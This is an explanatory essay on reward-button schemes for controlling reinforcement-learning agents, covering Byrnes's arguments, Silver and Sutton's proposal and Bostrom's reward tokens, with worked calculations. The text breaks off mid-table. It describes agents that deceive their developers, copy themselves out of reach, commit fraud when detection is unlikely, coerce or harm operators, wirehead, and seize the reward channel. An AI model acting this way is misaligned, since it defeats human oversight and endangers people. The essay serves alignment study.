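# Reward-button scenarios: AI that pursues a reward it cannot seize, and the limits of secure reward hardware

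## What a reward button is and how reward shapes a planning agent

A reward button is a switch that a person presses to give an artificial agent its reward. Suppose the button is on the wall of a locked room and wired to a computer, where a line of code sets the reward to 1 for each press and 0 otherwise. The agent sees the room through a camera, so it can see a press coming, but it has no arm to reach the button and no access to the computer. The operator, who decides when the agent gets its reward, offers to press the button if the agent writes a working app. The agent writes the app, and the operator tries it out and presses the button. In *Reward button alignment*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) compares the button to an addictive drug that the agent will want again after a few hits. He calls the arrangement a terrible plan, but analyses it because he expects people to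 try it.

The agent may want the button pressed long before it can do anything except earn the press. What happens before and after it gains other options depends on how reward affects an agent that plans.

### Reward, value and planning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a number, the reward, and adjusting the program so that it tends to get more reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual setup. At each time step, the program, called the agent, picks an action, the world moves into a new state, and code called the reward function computes the reward for that state. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards over all the steps. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal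 area minus the number of rocks there.

The code in that example has to inspect the grid. With a reward button, the code only reads a switch, and the operator does the hard part, deciding whether the work was good. The whole reward channel therefore needs protection, meaning everything between the event that earns the reward and the agent's learning: the evidence the operator looks at, the operator's decision, the button, the wire and the code. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent and the only one that trains it.

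The agent in the button scenario is a model-based reinforcement learner. It has a world model, learned from experience, that predicts the results of a plan, and a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good a situation or a plan is. It plans by running candidate plans through the world model and choosing the one whose predicted results have the highest estimated value. Some other reinforcement learners pick up little more than habits. Training makes the actions that came before a reward more likely, but no part of the program predicts what an action will lead to.

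A reward-maximising agent's behaviour depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Marcus Hutter illustrates this with chess in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. If the only reward is a 1 for winning, an agent that maximises just its next reward plays very badly, because on nearly every move that reward is 0 whatever it does. To play well, the agent needs a planning horizon (how far ahead it considers consequences) much longer than a game.

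Hutter sets the horizon as a number of steps. The other common method is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies reward for each step of delay. Small differences in this factor have large effects. Suppose each step is a day and the operator spends a year checking the work before pressing the button. With a discount factor of 0.99, the press is worth about 2.6% of an immediate one, so the agent has almost no reason to do the work. With 0.999, it is worth about 69%. If an agent values a delayed press enough to do a year's honest work for it, spending a year preparing something else can also be worthwhile to that agent.

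Credit assignment is the step in learning that determines which of the preceding events get credit for a reward. Byrnes includes the camera in the story so that the agent sees the button press. The sight of the press then comes reliably and immediately before each reward, so it will get the credit. If the operator hid the button and paused the agent while deciding, the last thing the agent experienced before the reward would be its own act of handing in the work.

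In Byrnes's account, the agent first chooses a plan using its current world model and value function, then carries it out. Only then does reward arrive (or fail to), and learning shifts the value function towards what the reward function returned. The agent therefore chooses a plan using an estimate formed from past rewards, and for a new sort of plan that estimate is an extrapolation. If the plan cannot be undone, any correction to the estimate comes too late to change the outcome.

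Researchers have proposed designs that instead evaluate plans before the agent carries them out. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggest giving reward for the states an agent anticipates, so that the current reward function would penalize a plan to replace it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, make a similar point about a box that issues rewards. An agent that pursues high output from the box has a motive to hack it, whereas an agent that uses the current box to score each plan's predicted outcome will find that hacking scores badly. A physical reward button can't score plans this way, because an operator presses it only after the agent has acted.

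### Three presses, worked through

Temporal-difference learning is the standard rule for correcting a value function, and the one Byrnes assumes. It changes the value $V$ of a situation like this:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r + \gamma V' - V)$$

Here $r$ is the reward that follows the situation, $V'$ is the value of the next situation, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The bracket is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value the agent had predicted. The learning rate sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update.

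Suppose the situation "the operator is pressing the button" starts with a value of 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. Each press brings a reward of 1, and nothing else of value follows. The first press closes half the gap between 0 and 1, raising the value to 0.5. The second closes half the remaining gap, raising it to 0.75, and the third raises it to 0.875.

Value also spreads to earlier events. Suppose that just before each press the agent sees the operator walk towards the button, and that the discount factor is 0.9. On the first occasion the walk gains no value, because the press that follows it has none yet. On the second the press is worth 0.5, so the walk's value moves halfway towards 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), to 0.225. On the third it reaches 0.45. The agent has never received a reward for the walk itself, but it now assigns value to seeing it.

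Suppose the world model gives a 90% chance of a press if the agent writes the app, 2% if it idles, and 1% if it tries to get at the button by some other route. (These percentages are invented.) The planner multiplies each by 0.875 and, ignoring delay, scores the plans at about 0.79, 0.02 and 0.01, so the agent writes the app. The app has no value of its own in this calculation. If the agent later learns something that raises its estimate for the other route from 1% to 95%, that route scores 0.83 and the agent chooses it, even though its value function hasn't changed.

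Three presses may be enough for a model-based agent, because most of its skill is in its world model and the presses only have to set its goal. Byrnes concedes that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, needed its reward function to fire millions of times, but he denies that all reinforcement learning works this way. For example, a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can book a table and work out the bus route for the next one. This argument is based on how people learn, so it applies to an agent only to the extent that the agent resembles them.

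### Wanting the task, the press or the signal

Here, an agent "wants" something when its value function gives that thing a high score and its planner looks for ways to bring it about.

When training goes well, the app works, the operator presses the button, and the reward signal in the computer goes to 1, all within a short time. An agent trained this way could end up wanting the task done, the button pressed, or the signal high, and its behaviour in training would look much the same in each case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes one way such a difference could arise. A simple agent may only link high reward with actions that please people, while a smarter one that understands its own implementation may notice that every past success also involved a high number being written to a particular place in memory.

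In situations that training did not include, an outcome can satisfy one of these wants without satisfying the others. If the app works but the operator has gone home and can't press the button, only an agent that wants the task done gets what it wants. If the app is broken but passes the operator's check, the operator presses the button, which satisfies an agent that wants the press or the signal but not one that wants a working app. If the agent finds a way to write a 1 directly into memory without the button being pressed, that helps only an agent that wants the signal.

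Writing the 1 into memory is wireheading: the agent sets its own reward signal directly, without the event that the signal was meant to record. The classic case involves rats. As Everitt and colleagues recount, experimenters in the 1950s put an electrode into the brain's pleasure centre, and the rats took to pressing a button that fed it, to the point of forgetting to eat and sleep. (That button is not a reward button in the present sense, since no operator stood between the rat and the current.)

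Wanting the button pressed is different from wanting reward itself. In his replies to readers, Byrnes insists that wanting a person to press the button is no more a wireheading motive than wanting to eat when hungry, even though both lead to reward. He thinks that under his assumptions the agent probably won't come to want reward as such, though he doesn't rule it out. One reason for caution is that an agent that cared only about presses might set the reward signal by accident. It would still get the reward, and its value function would then shift towards setting the signal again.

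Usage in the field is looser than this. Demski and Garrabrant apply the word wireheading to an agent that takes control of the button itself. Amodei and colleagues use it for tampering with the physical implementation of reward, and they worry most about cases with a human in the loop, where the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The narrow sense is worth keeping because the defences differ. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes a measure that works as designed but captures the goal badly from interference with the measuring itself. The first problem calls for a better measure, and the second calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. Neither remedy fits an agent that threatens the operator very well, because the operator really does press the button, the wire is intact, and the code counts correctly.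 The broader term "seizing the channel" covers such cases, and means gaining control of any part of the reward channel, including the operator.

Wireheading in the narrow sense is easy to produce on a small scale. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built a grid world with a reward dispenser for the agent to find and a tile that rewrites the agent's own inputs. The agent, which planned six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser until the tile came within six steps, then went straight for the tile. From then on every input was maximally rewarding and the agent did nothing useful. Agents can also wirehead without foresight. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a common method that adjusts behaviour without planning through a world model, had access to a signal of satisfied needs with a firm cap on its total return. In both tasks they ended their episodes with their needs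 relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned more reward at every setting the experimenters checked. A modest penalty for resetting the signal brought the agents back to the task. In both experiments the agent could reach the shortcut from the start, which a button in a locked room is supposed to prevent.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a reward controlled by humans goes back to Hutter's work on AIXI, first described in a 2000 technical report. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no computer could run exactly. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life. Hutter assumed that people would eventually supply that reward, since "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But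 in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he warns that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers, and adds that this problem is not specific to AIXI. Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, traces the warning to two pages of Hutter's 2005 book. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) still listed manipulation of the teacher among the social questions that someone ought to study before releasing an AIXI robot.

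In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether rewards under human control could keep a powerful AI cooperative. He proposed, among other things, secret number sequences that the AI would value but could not produce by itself.

Byrnes's discussion of the reward button grew out of a disagreement with researchers who expect powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning and who think they know, in outline, how to make it follow orders. In his April 2025 post, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he shares their expectation about reinforcement learning but disagrees that they know how to make such an AI follow orders. The agents he has in mind are more like MuZero, a 2019 game-playing program that plans with a learned model, than today's large language models. He discussed the reward button in comments that April and wrote a separate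 post about it in May.

People who accept these mechanics still disagree about three things. The first is what the agent comes to want, since the same presses are compatible with wanting the task done, the button pressed or the signal itself. The second is how much secure hardware protects. An air gap (the physical separation of a device from every network) or a cryptographic reward token can guard the button and the code, but the operator has to look at the agent's work, and the agent could influence the operator through it. The third is how long the delay would last if the button only postpones the day when the agent can take its reward by force or fraud, and whether anyone could get enough done before then to justify having built the agent.

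## The view that the agent will work for the button until it can take it

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes argues that a reward button would work for a while. He thinks an agent that wants a button press badly enough would do almost any job whose result the operator can check, but that the same desire would lead it to take over the button once it could. He claims that a developer can deliberately make an agent want the press by following a short list of instructions, not that every agent with a reward button would end up this way.

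He'd rather see the idea "in the incinerator", but he thinks it sounds less foolish as a temporary measure. The agent could work on a better plan for alignment (getting an AI to try to do what its developers intend) while the button keeps it cooperative. He doubts that this would work either.

The agent in his argument is what he calls brain-like AGI, which nobody has built. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI that can figure out how to do unfamiliar things, such as running a company or inventing a technology. "Brain-like" means it uses the same kinds of algorithms as a human brain to do this. It plans with a world model and a value function, and it keeps learning for as long as it runs. Several of his replies to critics depend on this continued learning.

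### Making the agent want the press

The agent must experience some button presses before it will work for them. Byrnes points out that people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by learning that they exist. A description of the button changes only the agent's world model, which can then predict that a press will bring reward. The value function still scores a press at zero, so a plan that leads to a press scores no higher than one that doesn't.

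The agent's other sources of reward have to be weak compared with the button. A designer might have included a curiosity drive, for example, which rewards the agent for finding things out. Suppose, for illustration, that a press is worth 1 and takes a month's work, while curiosity yields 0.05 a day. A month of curiosity is then worth 1.5, so the agent ignores the operator's offer. Byrnes suggests making the rival rewards much smaller, or switching them off and resetting the value function to zero before the first press. He thinks this needn't make the agent less capable. Resetting the value function doesn't change the world model, so the agent keeps its knowledge.

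One reader objected that human addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, or look for a better one, so a smart agent might not keep wanting the button pressed either. Byrnes replied that a person's wish to quit comes from other drives, which his instructions remove. He granted that the agent might look for something better, such as having other red buttons pressed as well, but said that after a few presses without reward it would learn that only the real button brings reward. This reply works only for an agent that keeps learning. If its developers froze the value function after training, the agent could go on pursuing the wrong buttons indefinitely.

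The third condition is that the agent sees the press, so that credit assignment has an obvious event to settle on. Byrnes calls this alignment on "easy mode". If a developer wanted the agent to value being helpful, no single visible event would come just before every reward, and the credit could go to any number of things that happened to accompany help. (He also considers hiding the button, and expects that version to go wrong in a different way.)

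He also wants the agent to understand the world fairly well before the first press, perhaps from time in a closed training environment with YouTube videos. He doesn't say why, but the mechanism suggests it's because credit can only go to something the agent already represents. If it had no concept of a person or a button, it might attach the value to a particular movement on the camera feed instead of to the press. The agent also needs to understand the world to work out how to earn the next press.

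Finally, the operator should have a record of keeping promises to press the button. If the operator keeps only half of these promises, the score of every honest plan falls by half, while the score of a plan to take the button does not change.

A few presses should then be enough, since they only have to set the agent's goal, whereas AlphaZero's rewards had to teach it a skill. Besides the restaurant meal, Byrnes gives the example of the moon landing, which people managed without millions of practice attempts. They expected it to bring good things such as status and job security, and then worked out how to do it.

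Another reader asked how this fits with animal training, which takes a lot of repetition. Byrnes answered that a trainer has to reward a dog for small steps towards walking on its hind legs because the dog can't understand the offer of a treat for doing it, while an agent that understands English can. He concedes elsewhere that nobody has yet invented a learning algorithm that handles rare rewards and new situations this well, so his estimate of how many presses it would take is a prediction about a future algorithm.

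### A billion dollars for one press

In Byrnes's main example, the operator gives the agent a bank account with $100,000 and tells it to make money. If the operator can later withdraw $1 billion from the account, they will press the button, but only after a year of checks for law-breaking or other "funny business". The operator alone decides what counts as funny business, so the agent should ask in advance if it isn't sure.

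The agent in this example cares only about the press, but it might still behave well. Suppose it estimates that an honest business has a 30% chance of reaching $1 billion and that a fraudulent one has a 50% chance. (These figures are invented too.) If a year of checks exposes the fraud 60% of the time, fraud gives only a 20% chance of a press, and the agent runs the honest business. If the checks expose the fraud only 30% of the time, fraud gives a 35% chance, and the agent cheats. The year's wait lowers the value of both plans equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent cheats if the chance of detection is below 40%, and it doesn't consider the people it would defraud.

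Under the offer, the operator decides afterwards whether the agent's acts were acceptable. Any doubtful act therefore puts the button press at risk, which gives the agent a reason to ask first. A written list of forbidden acts would instead give it a reason to look for something harmful that the list left out. Byrnes also stresses how little the operator needs to know. Ordinary lawyers and accountants can do the checks, and a year gives the police or an angry public time to expose hidden problems.

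The example came from an argument in the comments under *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A reader suggested that AI companies would have to solve a large part of alignment just to make capable products. The reader argued that if training rewards whatever looks good, an AI will learn to produce impressive but unsound research papers, or code that passes its tests but doesn't work. Progress would then stall until someone fixed the underlying problem.

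Byrnes's answer was to give people a reward button and tell them not to press it until they're sure they won't regret it. An undo option could also reverse whatever the agent learned from a mistaken press. Presses would then be rare, but he expects any AGI to be able to learn from rare rewards.

The reader replied that waiting for human judgement would throw away most of the value of automation. Byrnes disagreed because, in his example, the agent does all of the work and the person only judges the result, much as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. His argument seems right for products whose faults show up in use, but it is weaker where the harm takes longer than the waiting period to appear. Byrnes makes an exception for alignment research, where a convincing answer can be wrong and experts have disagreed for years about which answers are right.

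All of this assumes that the agent has no better way to get the button pressed. Byrnes assumes that it can't yet brainwash the operator, steal the button or kidnap the operator's children, and that it can't send out a copy of itself to gather the resources to do these things later. He admits that this is "rather implausible" for an agent that can make $1 billion on its own. As alternatives, he suggests setting a smaller task, such as writing a successful app, or assuming much better security, such as secret reward tokens in an air-gapped bunker.

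The agent may keep working for the button only if its chance of taking it is very small. Suppose the agent adds up discounted rewards, with the discount factor of 0.999 a day used earlier. If the operator reliably gives it one press at the end of every year, that future is worth about 2.3 immediate presses. If the agent controls the button and can have it pressed every day, its future is worth about 1,000. Trying to take the button is then the better plan if the chance of success is more than about 0.23%, even if failure means that the agent never gets another press.

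Byrnes doubts that brains add up rewards like this. In his account, people act on an idea if it seems good enough, and it seems good because it involves something that has tended to come just before reward. Such an agent might not find a thousand presses a thousand times as attractive as one. So the 0.23% figure applies to a textbook reinforcement learner, and nobody can calculate the equivalent for the agent he has in mind.

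The reader added that if an agent could take the button but left it alone for the whole year, that would be good news about alignment. Byrnes agreed, but said he was describing an agent that can't take the button and would if it could. An operator who sees only a year of good behaviour can't tell whether the agent is unwilling to take the button or just unable to.

### Why it would look like a success

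Developers of reinforcement learning systems deal with bad behaviour through what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners scored points by spinning in circles while on fire. Its developers could have responded by rewarding it for passing markers along the course, or by removing the objects that gave it points.

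Byrnes thinks this method works well today and will keep working for some time. It would work especially well with a reward button, since the operator can choose not to press it when a result disappoints. With each round, the agents would get more useful and earn more money, even if no one had made progress on what the agents want.

The method fails when an agent plans well enough to take the developers into account. If they will shut it down or retrain it for certain behaviour, the agent can plan around that, which Byrnes compares to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. The agent might hide its intentions and behave well while it gathers resources and copies itself somewhere the developers can't reach. Byrnes expects it to change rather sharply from a profitable product to a threat to human survival. He compares this to slavery, which made money for slave owners until the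 slaves revolted.

An agent that is only just able to think of deceiving its developers will probably do it badly, and they'll notice. Byrnes accepts that there might be such warnings, but he expects developers to treat them as ordinary bugs, train the behaviour away, think they have solved the problem, and go on to build more capable agents. This part of his case is a prediction about how companies behave, and better reward hardware wouldn't change that behaviour.

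*Foom & Doom 2*, which Byrnes published in June 2025, explains why he expects an agent to be this ruthless even after it has spent years being useful to people. Someone who sees a man queue and get an ice cream learns that queueing is possible and leads to ice cream. This gives the observer a reason to queue only if they already like ice cream. Most people also have social drives that make them want to fit in, or to do what someone they admire is doing. An agent whose reward function contains nothing like these drives learns facts about people by watching them, but doesn't come to care about them.

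He thinks large language models are different because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text. When people in that text behave kindly, it usually isn't the first step of a plot, so a model that imitates them and seems kind probably isn't plotting either. He doesn't think the argument about ruthless agents fully applies to such models, though he expects it to apply more as reinforcement learning makes up more of their training. His argument about the button is strongest for an agent that learned everything from reward.

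### Silver and Sutton's user-guided rewards

David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, and Richard Sutton, who helped found the field, have proposed building agents close to this type. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI is running out of useful human data and that the next generation of agents will learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years.

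They want these agents to learn from "grounded rewards", which measure an action's consequences in the world. If an expert scores an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover better strategies that the expert underrates. A health assistant could instead get its reward from the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. The reward can also come from a person, as long as they are reporting a result, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty.

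An agent that pursued only one of these signals would be hard to direct, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user guide which signals it pursues. A neural network would serve as the reward function. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might calculate the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also say from time to time how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust its mix of signals to match. Silver and Sutton describe this as two levels of optimisation, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it.

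They acknowledge that agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that an agent that no longer thinks in human terms may be harder to understand. But they also see a safety benefit, because "misaligned reward functions can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They add that, as when people set goals for each other, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

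Byrnes agrees with much of this, including the prediction that such agents will be powerful, but he objects to the rewards. An agent rewarded for the user's heart rate and steps could earn a high reward by forcing the user to exercise all day on pain of death, or by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. If the goal is a good Spanish exam result in five years, the agent could spend those years acquiring money by any available means and then bribe the examiner.

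The user's feedback is supposed to prevent this. Byrnes pictures this feedback as two buttons, marked "good" and "bad", which train a small learning system inside the reward function. The small system chooses the main agent's reward from, say, a hundred-dimensional range of possibilities. Byrnes says he isn't sure he has understood the design, but if he has, he thinks the feedback doesn't help, because every reward the small system could choose would lead a capable agent to do something terrible.

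Silver and Sutton note that their design can also be seen as one in which the user's feedback is the agent's single overall reward and the other signals are means to it. Seen this way, the proposal is effectively a reward button. The agent would satisfy the user as long as that was the easiest way to get good feedback, and Byrnes expects it to coerce or alter the user once doing so became easier.

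A reader of Byrnes's post thought the examples were unfair, because a weak agent's attempts to bully the user will fail and bring bad feedback, so it should learn early on that bullying is a bad idea. Byrnes compared this to predicting that AlphaZero, having learned that losing its queen is bad, could never discover a good queen sacrifice. A learner that is good enough to be dangerous will revise an early lesson when its circumstances change. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that keeps exploring and learning, which is the sort Silver and Sutton want to build. It doesn't prove that such an agent would ever try bullying again, because an agent that avoids an option may never find out that the option has changed.

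Another reader suggested that Silver might accept most of the criticism and still expect developers to solve the problem by trial and error before agents could do irreparable damage. This seems to be the real disagreement. Trial and error is the same debugging loop, and it works only while the agent can't prevent people from changing its reward. Silver and Sutton don't explain why an agent with goals years in the future would let people do this, and Byrnes can't show when it would stop letting them. He adds that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution, though he guesses that it does and is working on it.

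Sutton replied to Byrnes on X on 25 April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. In an earlier talk, Sutton had asked whether people were right to feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes responds that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is itself full of predictions about AIs that don't exist, which its authors reached by reasoning about algorithms. He thinks they should reason about the agents' motives in the same way.

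Both men have since set up companies to pursue this kind of learning. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. In April, Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government investor, announced that it was backing the company. By September, Fortune (2026) was describing Ineffable as committed to reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) through reinforcement learning. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

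Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, announce Sequoia's investment in Silver's company and describe a system with no pre-training on human data and no imitation. This is an investor's description of a plan, so it is weak evidence of what the company will build. Byrnes credits imitation of human text for the decent behaviour of current language models. An agent without it would depend on its reward function for any concern about people.

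### What the agent would do with the button

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes lists several things the agent might do if it took over, and he doesn't know which is most likely. It might force people to press the button over and over, drug or brainwash them into wanting to press it, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons and connect each of them to itself. He thinks it would probably want to kill most or all humans if it could, since they might interfere with the buttons, but he can also imagine it breeding domesticated humans who love pressing them.

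He is unsure because all of these plans would be new to the agent. In training, it only saw people press the button, so it has to guess the value of a robot's press from how much it resembles a person's. If the agent tried the robot once, it would get the reward, because the reward function counts presses regardless of who makes them. It would then learn to value robot presses too, and people would no longer be useful to it. But an agent that thought of a press as something only a person can do might never build the robot, and might keep a supply of people instead.

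Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 2* that for an agent which keeps learning, wrong guesses of this sort matter only when the agent does something it can't undo, such as permanently editing its own reward function or creating another AI, or when it refuses to try something and so never discovers what the reward would have been. Many people likewise refuse to try addictive drugs, and some even take medicine that stops the drug from feeling good. An agent might similarly change its own reward function to protect its current desires, which would then become permanent. An agent that can take over the button has the opportunity to do both, so training gives the operator the least information about the agent in the situation where it matters most.

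Byrnes is confident that the outcome would be bad. Free and powerful people can destroy reward buttons, so the agent has a reason to keep people from being free or powerful. But he thinks this kind of AI is very unlikely to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, which researchers call s-risk. One reader found that ironic, having just pictured an enormous number of people forced to press buttons forever. Byrnes replied that the term is for cases such as unimaginable torture spread across many galaxies, and that many very bad outcomes don't qualify. His confidence that s-risk is so unlikely is a little hard to reconcile with his claim, made just before, that nobody can predict how the agent would treat the people it kept.

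### Whether it is cruel to the agent

Byrnes also worries about the agent's welfare. His first reaction is that controlling an agent with a reward button is probably cruel, just as it would be cruel to get a person addicted to a drug and then offer more only in return for obedience. He takes this seriously because he expects brain-like AGI to have a good claim to being conscious and mattering morally.

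On reflection he finds the case less clear. Much of what makes addiction terrible is the misery of going without, and it might be possible to build an agent that is strongly drawn to the button press but doesn't suffer much while it waits, though he doesn't know whether anyone could do this. A planner needs only a difference in value between getting the press and not getting it, and the mathematics doesn't require the lower value to feel like anything. But his argument relies on the agent resembling a human brain, and in human brains strong craving and distress often go together.

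His own instructions may make the problem worse. To explain to the reader who asked about addicts why nothing would compete with the button, he compared an agent whose other drives have been turned off to a person with clinical depression, for whom music, company and curiosity have lost their appeal. Such an agent would also have only one source of satisfaction, which someone else controls and, in the billion-dollar example, withholds for at least a year. Leaving the agent some other pleasures might be kinder, but it would weaken the operator's control over it.

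Byrnes's remaining consolation is that the arrangement can't last, so if it is a moral tragedy, it will at least be short. But on his account, it would probably end with the agent taking the button.

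## The view that an unseizable reward can keep an agent cooperating

Byrnes's agent works for the button presses until it finds a way to seize the button. In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had asked whether a designer could arrange an AI's goals and rewards so that trying to seize the reward would never seem worth the risk, even to an AI that would probably succeed. He offered the idea tentatively and gave several reasons why it might fail.

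The chapter treats the control of an AI as a version of the principal-agent problem in economics. A principal might hire an agent to find a house, but the agent has its own interests and knows things the principal doesn't. In a summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher explains that Bostrom sorts the remedies into those that limit what an AI can do and those that choose what it wants. Bostrom puts incentive methods in the first group because they change the AI's circumstances so that cooperation serves its goals. Danaher finds this slightly confusing, since incentives seem to overlap with the choice of goals. Bostrom's best version does overlap with it, because a designer must give the AI a particular goal as well as the right rewards.

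### The inert button and the secret numbers

Bostrom's red button works the opposite way from Byrnes's. It sits in a command bunker, and the AI's final goal (what it wants for its own sake) is that nobody ever presses it. The button could be made of Play-Doh, because the AI objects to the press itself, not its effects. To keep cooperating, the AI only has to believe that serving its principal makes a press less likely than rebelling would. It doesn't need to be able to find out whether the button has been pressed.

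The AI can't achieve this goal by wireheading. Feeding its own cameras a picture of an untouched button wouldn't satisfy the goal, which concerns the actual button in the bunker. But the operator can carry out the threat only once, because after a press the AI can never achieve its goal and has no further reason to cooperate. An AI that captured the bunker could also guard the button better than any operator would.

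Bostrom's refinement replaces the single threat with a series of rewards, which he calls cryptographic reward tokens. Before the AI exists, its designers generate a stock of secret numbers, each the key to a cipher, and build the AI to value receiving them highly. The operator keeps the tokens somewhere secure and hands them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates. If the AI tries to take them, the operator destroys them.

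Bostrom thought that wireheading couldn't produce such a token. Each token is one particular number from an astronomically large set, so writing a high number into memory wouldn't be enough. He doesn't explain the mechanism, but presumably the AI carries the ciphers and can test a number against them, while the ciphers don't reveal the numbers that open them. The AI might be able to rewrite the test so that any number passed. But if it wanted the real tokens, it would judge that plan by its present goal and see no gain in it, like the agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example that scores plans with its current reward box. Whether actual ciphers and hardware would be secure is a separate question.

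### Why the next token is worth so much

On the earlier figures, a textbook reinforcement learner would try to take the button even at a 0.23% chance of success, because control would bring so many later presses. Bostrom proposes making later rewards nearly worthless compared with the next one. He gives the AI a bounded utility function, which caps the total satisfaction it can get. The first token provides 99% of that maximum, the second provides 99% of what is left, and so on. An AI that stole a million tokens would therefore get at most 1% of the maximum more than an AI that received only the first.

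Let the utility still available be 1. The next token carries a share $a$ of it, and all later tokens together carry $1-a$. "Defecting" means trying to take the tokens, or doing anything else short of the AI's best for its principal. Let $p_c$ and $p_d$ be the risks of losing the next token when cooperating and when defecting, and let $V_c$ and $V_d$ be the shares of the later utility that the AI expects in each case. Cooperating is worth

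$$a(1-p_c) + (1-a)V_c$$

and defecting is worth the same expression with $p_d$ and $V_d$. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by $a$ shows that cooperation wins when

$$p_d - p_c > \frac{1-a}{a}\,(V_d - V_c)$$

The left side is the extra risk to the next token. The right side is what the AI might gain later by defecting, multiplied by a factor of about 0.0101 when $a$ is 0.99. Since $V_d$ and $V_c$ can't differ by more than 1, an extra risk of just over one percentage point deters every defection, however many tokens it might bring.

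Bostrom supposes that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and that cooperating brings the risk below 1%. If the risks are exactly 2% and 1%, an AI that always cooperates expects 99% of the next token's value and 99% of the value of everything after it, which is 0.990 of the remaining utility. An AI that defects expects 98% of the next token's value, which is about 0.970 of the remaining utility. Getting every later token in the world would add only 0.01, so its total is at most 0.980. The AI therefore cooperates, even though it believes it would have a 98% chance of getting its next token if it defected.

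These figures assume that the value belongs to one particular token and disappears when the operator destroys it, which Bostrom does not specify. If the AI simply counted tokens, losing one would only delay its reward, because the next to arrive would count as its first. The operator would then have to threaten the whole supply.

### An operator less reliable than a theft

Now suppose the AI expects the operator to default 5% of the time and a seizure to fail only 3% of the time. Cooperation is worth about 0.95. Defection is worth 97% of the next token's value, or 0.96, plus whatever the stolen tokens bring later. The AI defects even though the difference is only about 0.01, because an AI that maximises expected utility will act on any difference.

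Bostrom raises this objection himself, without the numbers. The AI could reasonably worry that the operator will have a change of heart, demand more work for the same token, fail to notice that it has done its part, or become incapacitated. Danaher's summary adds a change of regime, and notes that the AI might guard against such events in ways that threaten people. For example, an AI whose tokens depend on one person's health has a reason to keep that person under close guard.

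A larger reward can't make up for this distrust. An employer with a bad reputation can still attract workers by raising wages, but the next token is already worth 99% of everything the AI could still get, so increasing its value could add at most one percentage point. The scheme therefore depends almost entirely on whether the AI is more likely to get the reward from the operator than by stealing it. The operator can lower the risk of default by keeping promises, but illness, accidents and politics keep that risk above some minimum. The chance that a theft fails has no obvious minimum, and it falls as the AI becomes more capable. Bostrom thinks that even an AI confined to a box would be a strong opponent, and that an AI outside one might take over a human-run reward system with very little effort.

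His other objection is that the operator must be able to tell whether the AI's results are good for people. In the inequality, careless or harmful work counts as defecting, but it adds to the risk of losing a token only if the operator notices. When the operator can't tell good work from bad, $p_d$ equals $p_c$ and nothing deters the bad work. Secure storage doesn't help, because the AI receives its tokens in the normal way.

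### How quickly the incentive runs down

Bostrom's figures imply a further problem that his passage doesn't mention. A hundredth of the utility remains after the first token, a ten-thousandth after the second, and a millionth after the third. This wouldn't matter if the AI wanted only tokens, because it would pursue the last millionth as hard as the first 99%. But if it also cared very slightly about something else, such as finishing a calculation or staying switched on, that preference could outweigh all the remaining tokens within a few payments. Bostrom also wants the tokens to arrive quickly, and at one a day the AI would reach that point within a week.

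A smaller share per token makes the incentive last longer but also makes it weaker. Suppose a theft would raise the AI's expected share of the later utility from 0.9 to 1. The inequality then gives these figures:

| Share of the remaining utility in each token | Extra risk needed to deter the theft | Tokens until a millionth or less remains |
|---|---|---|
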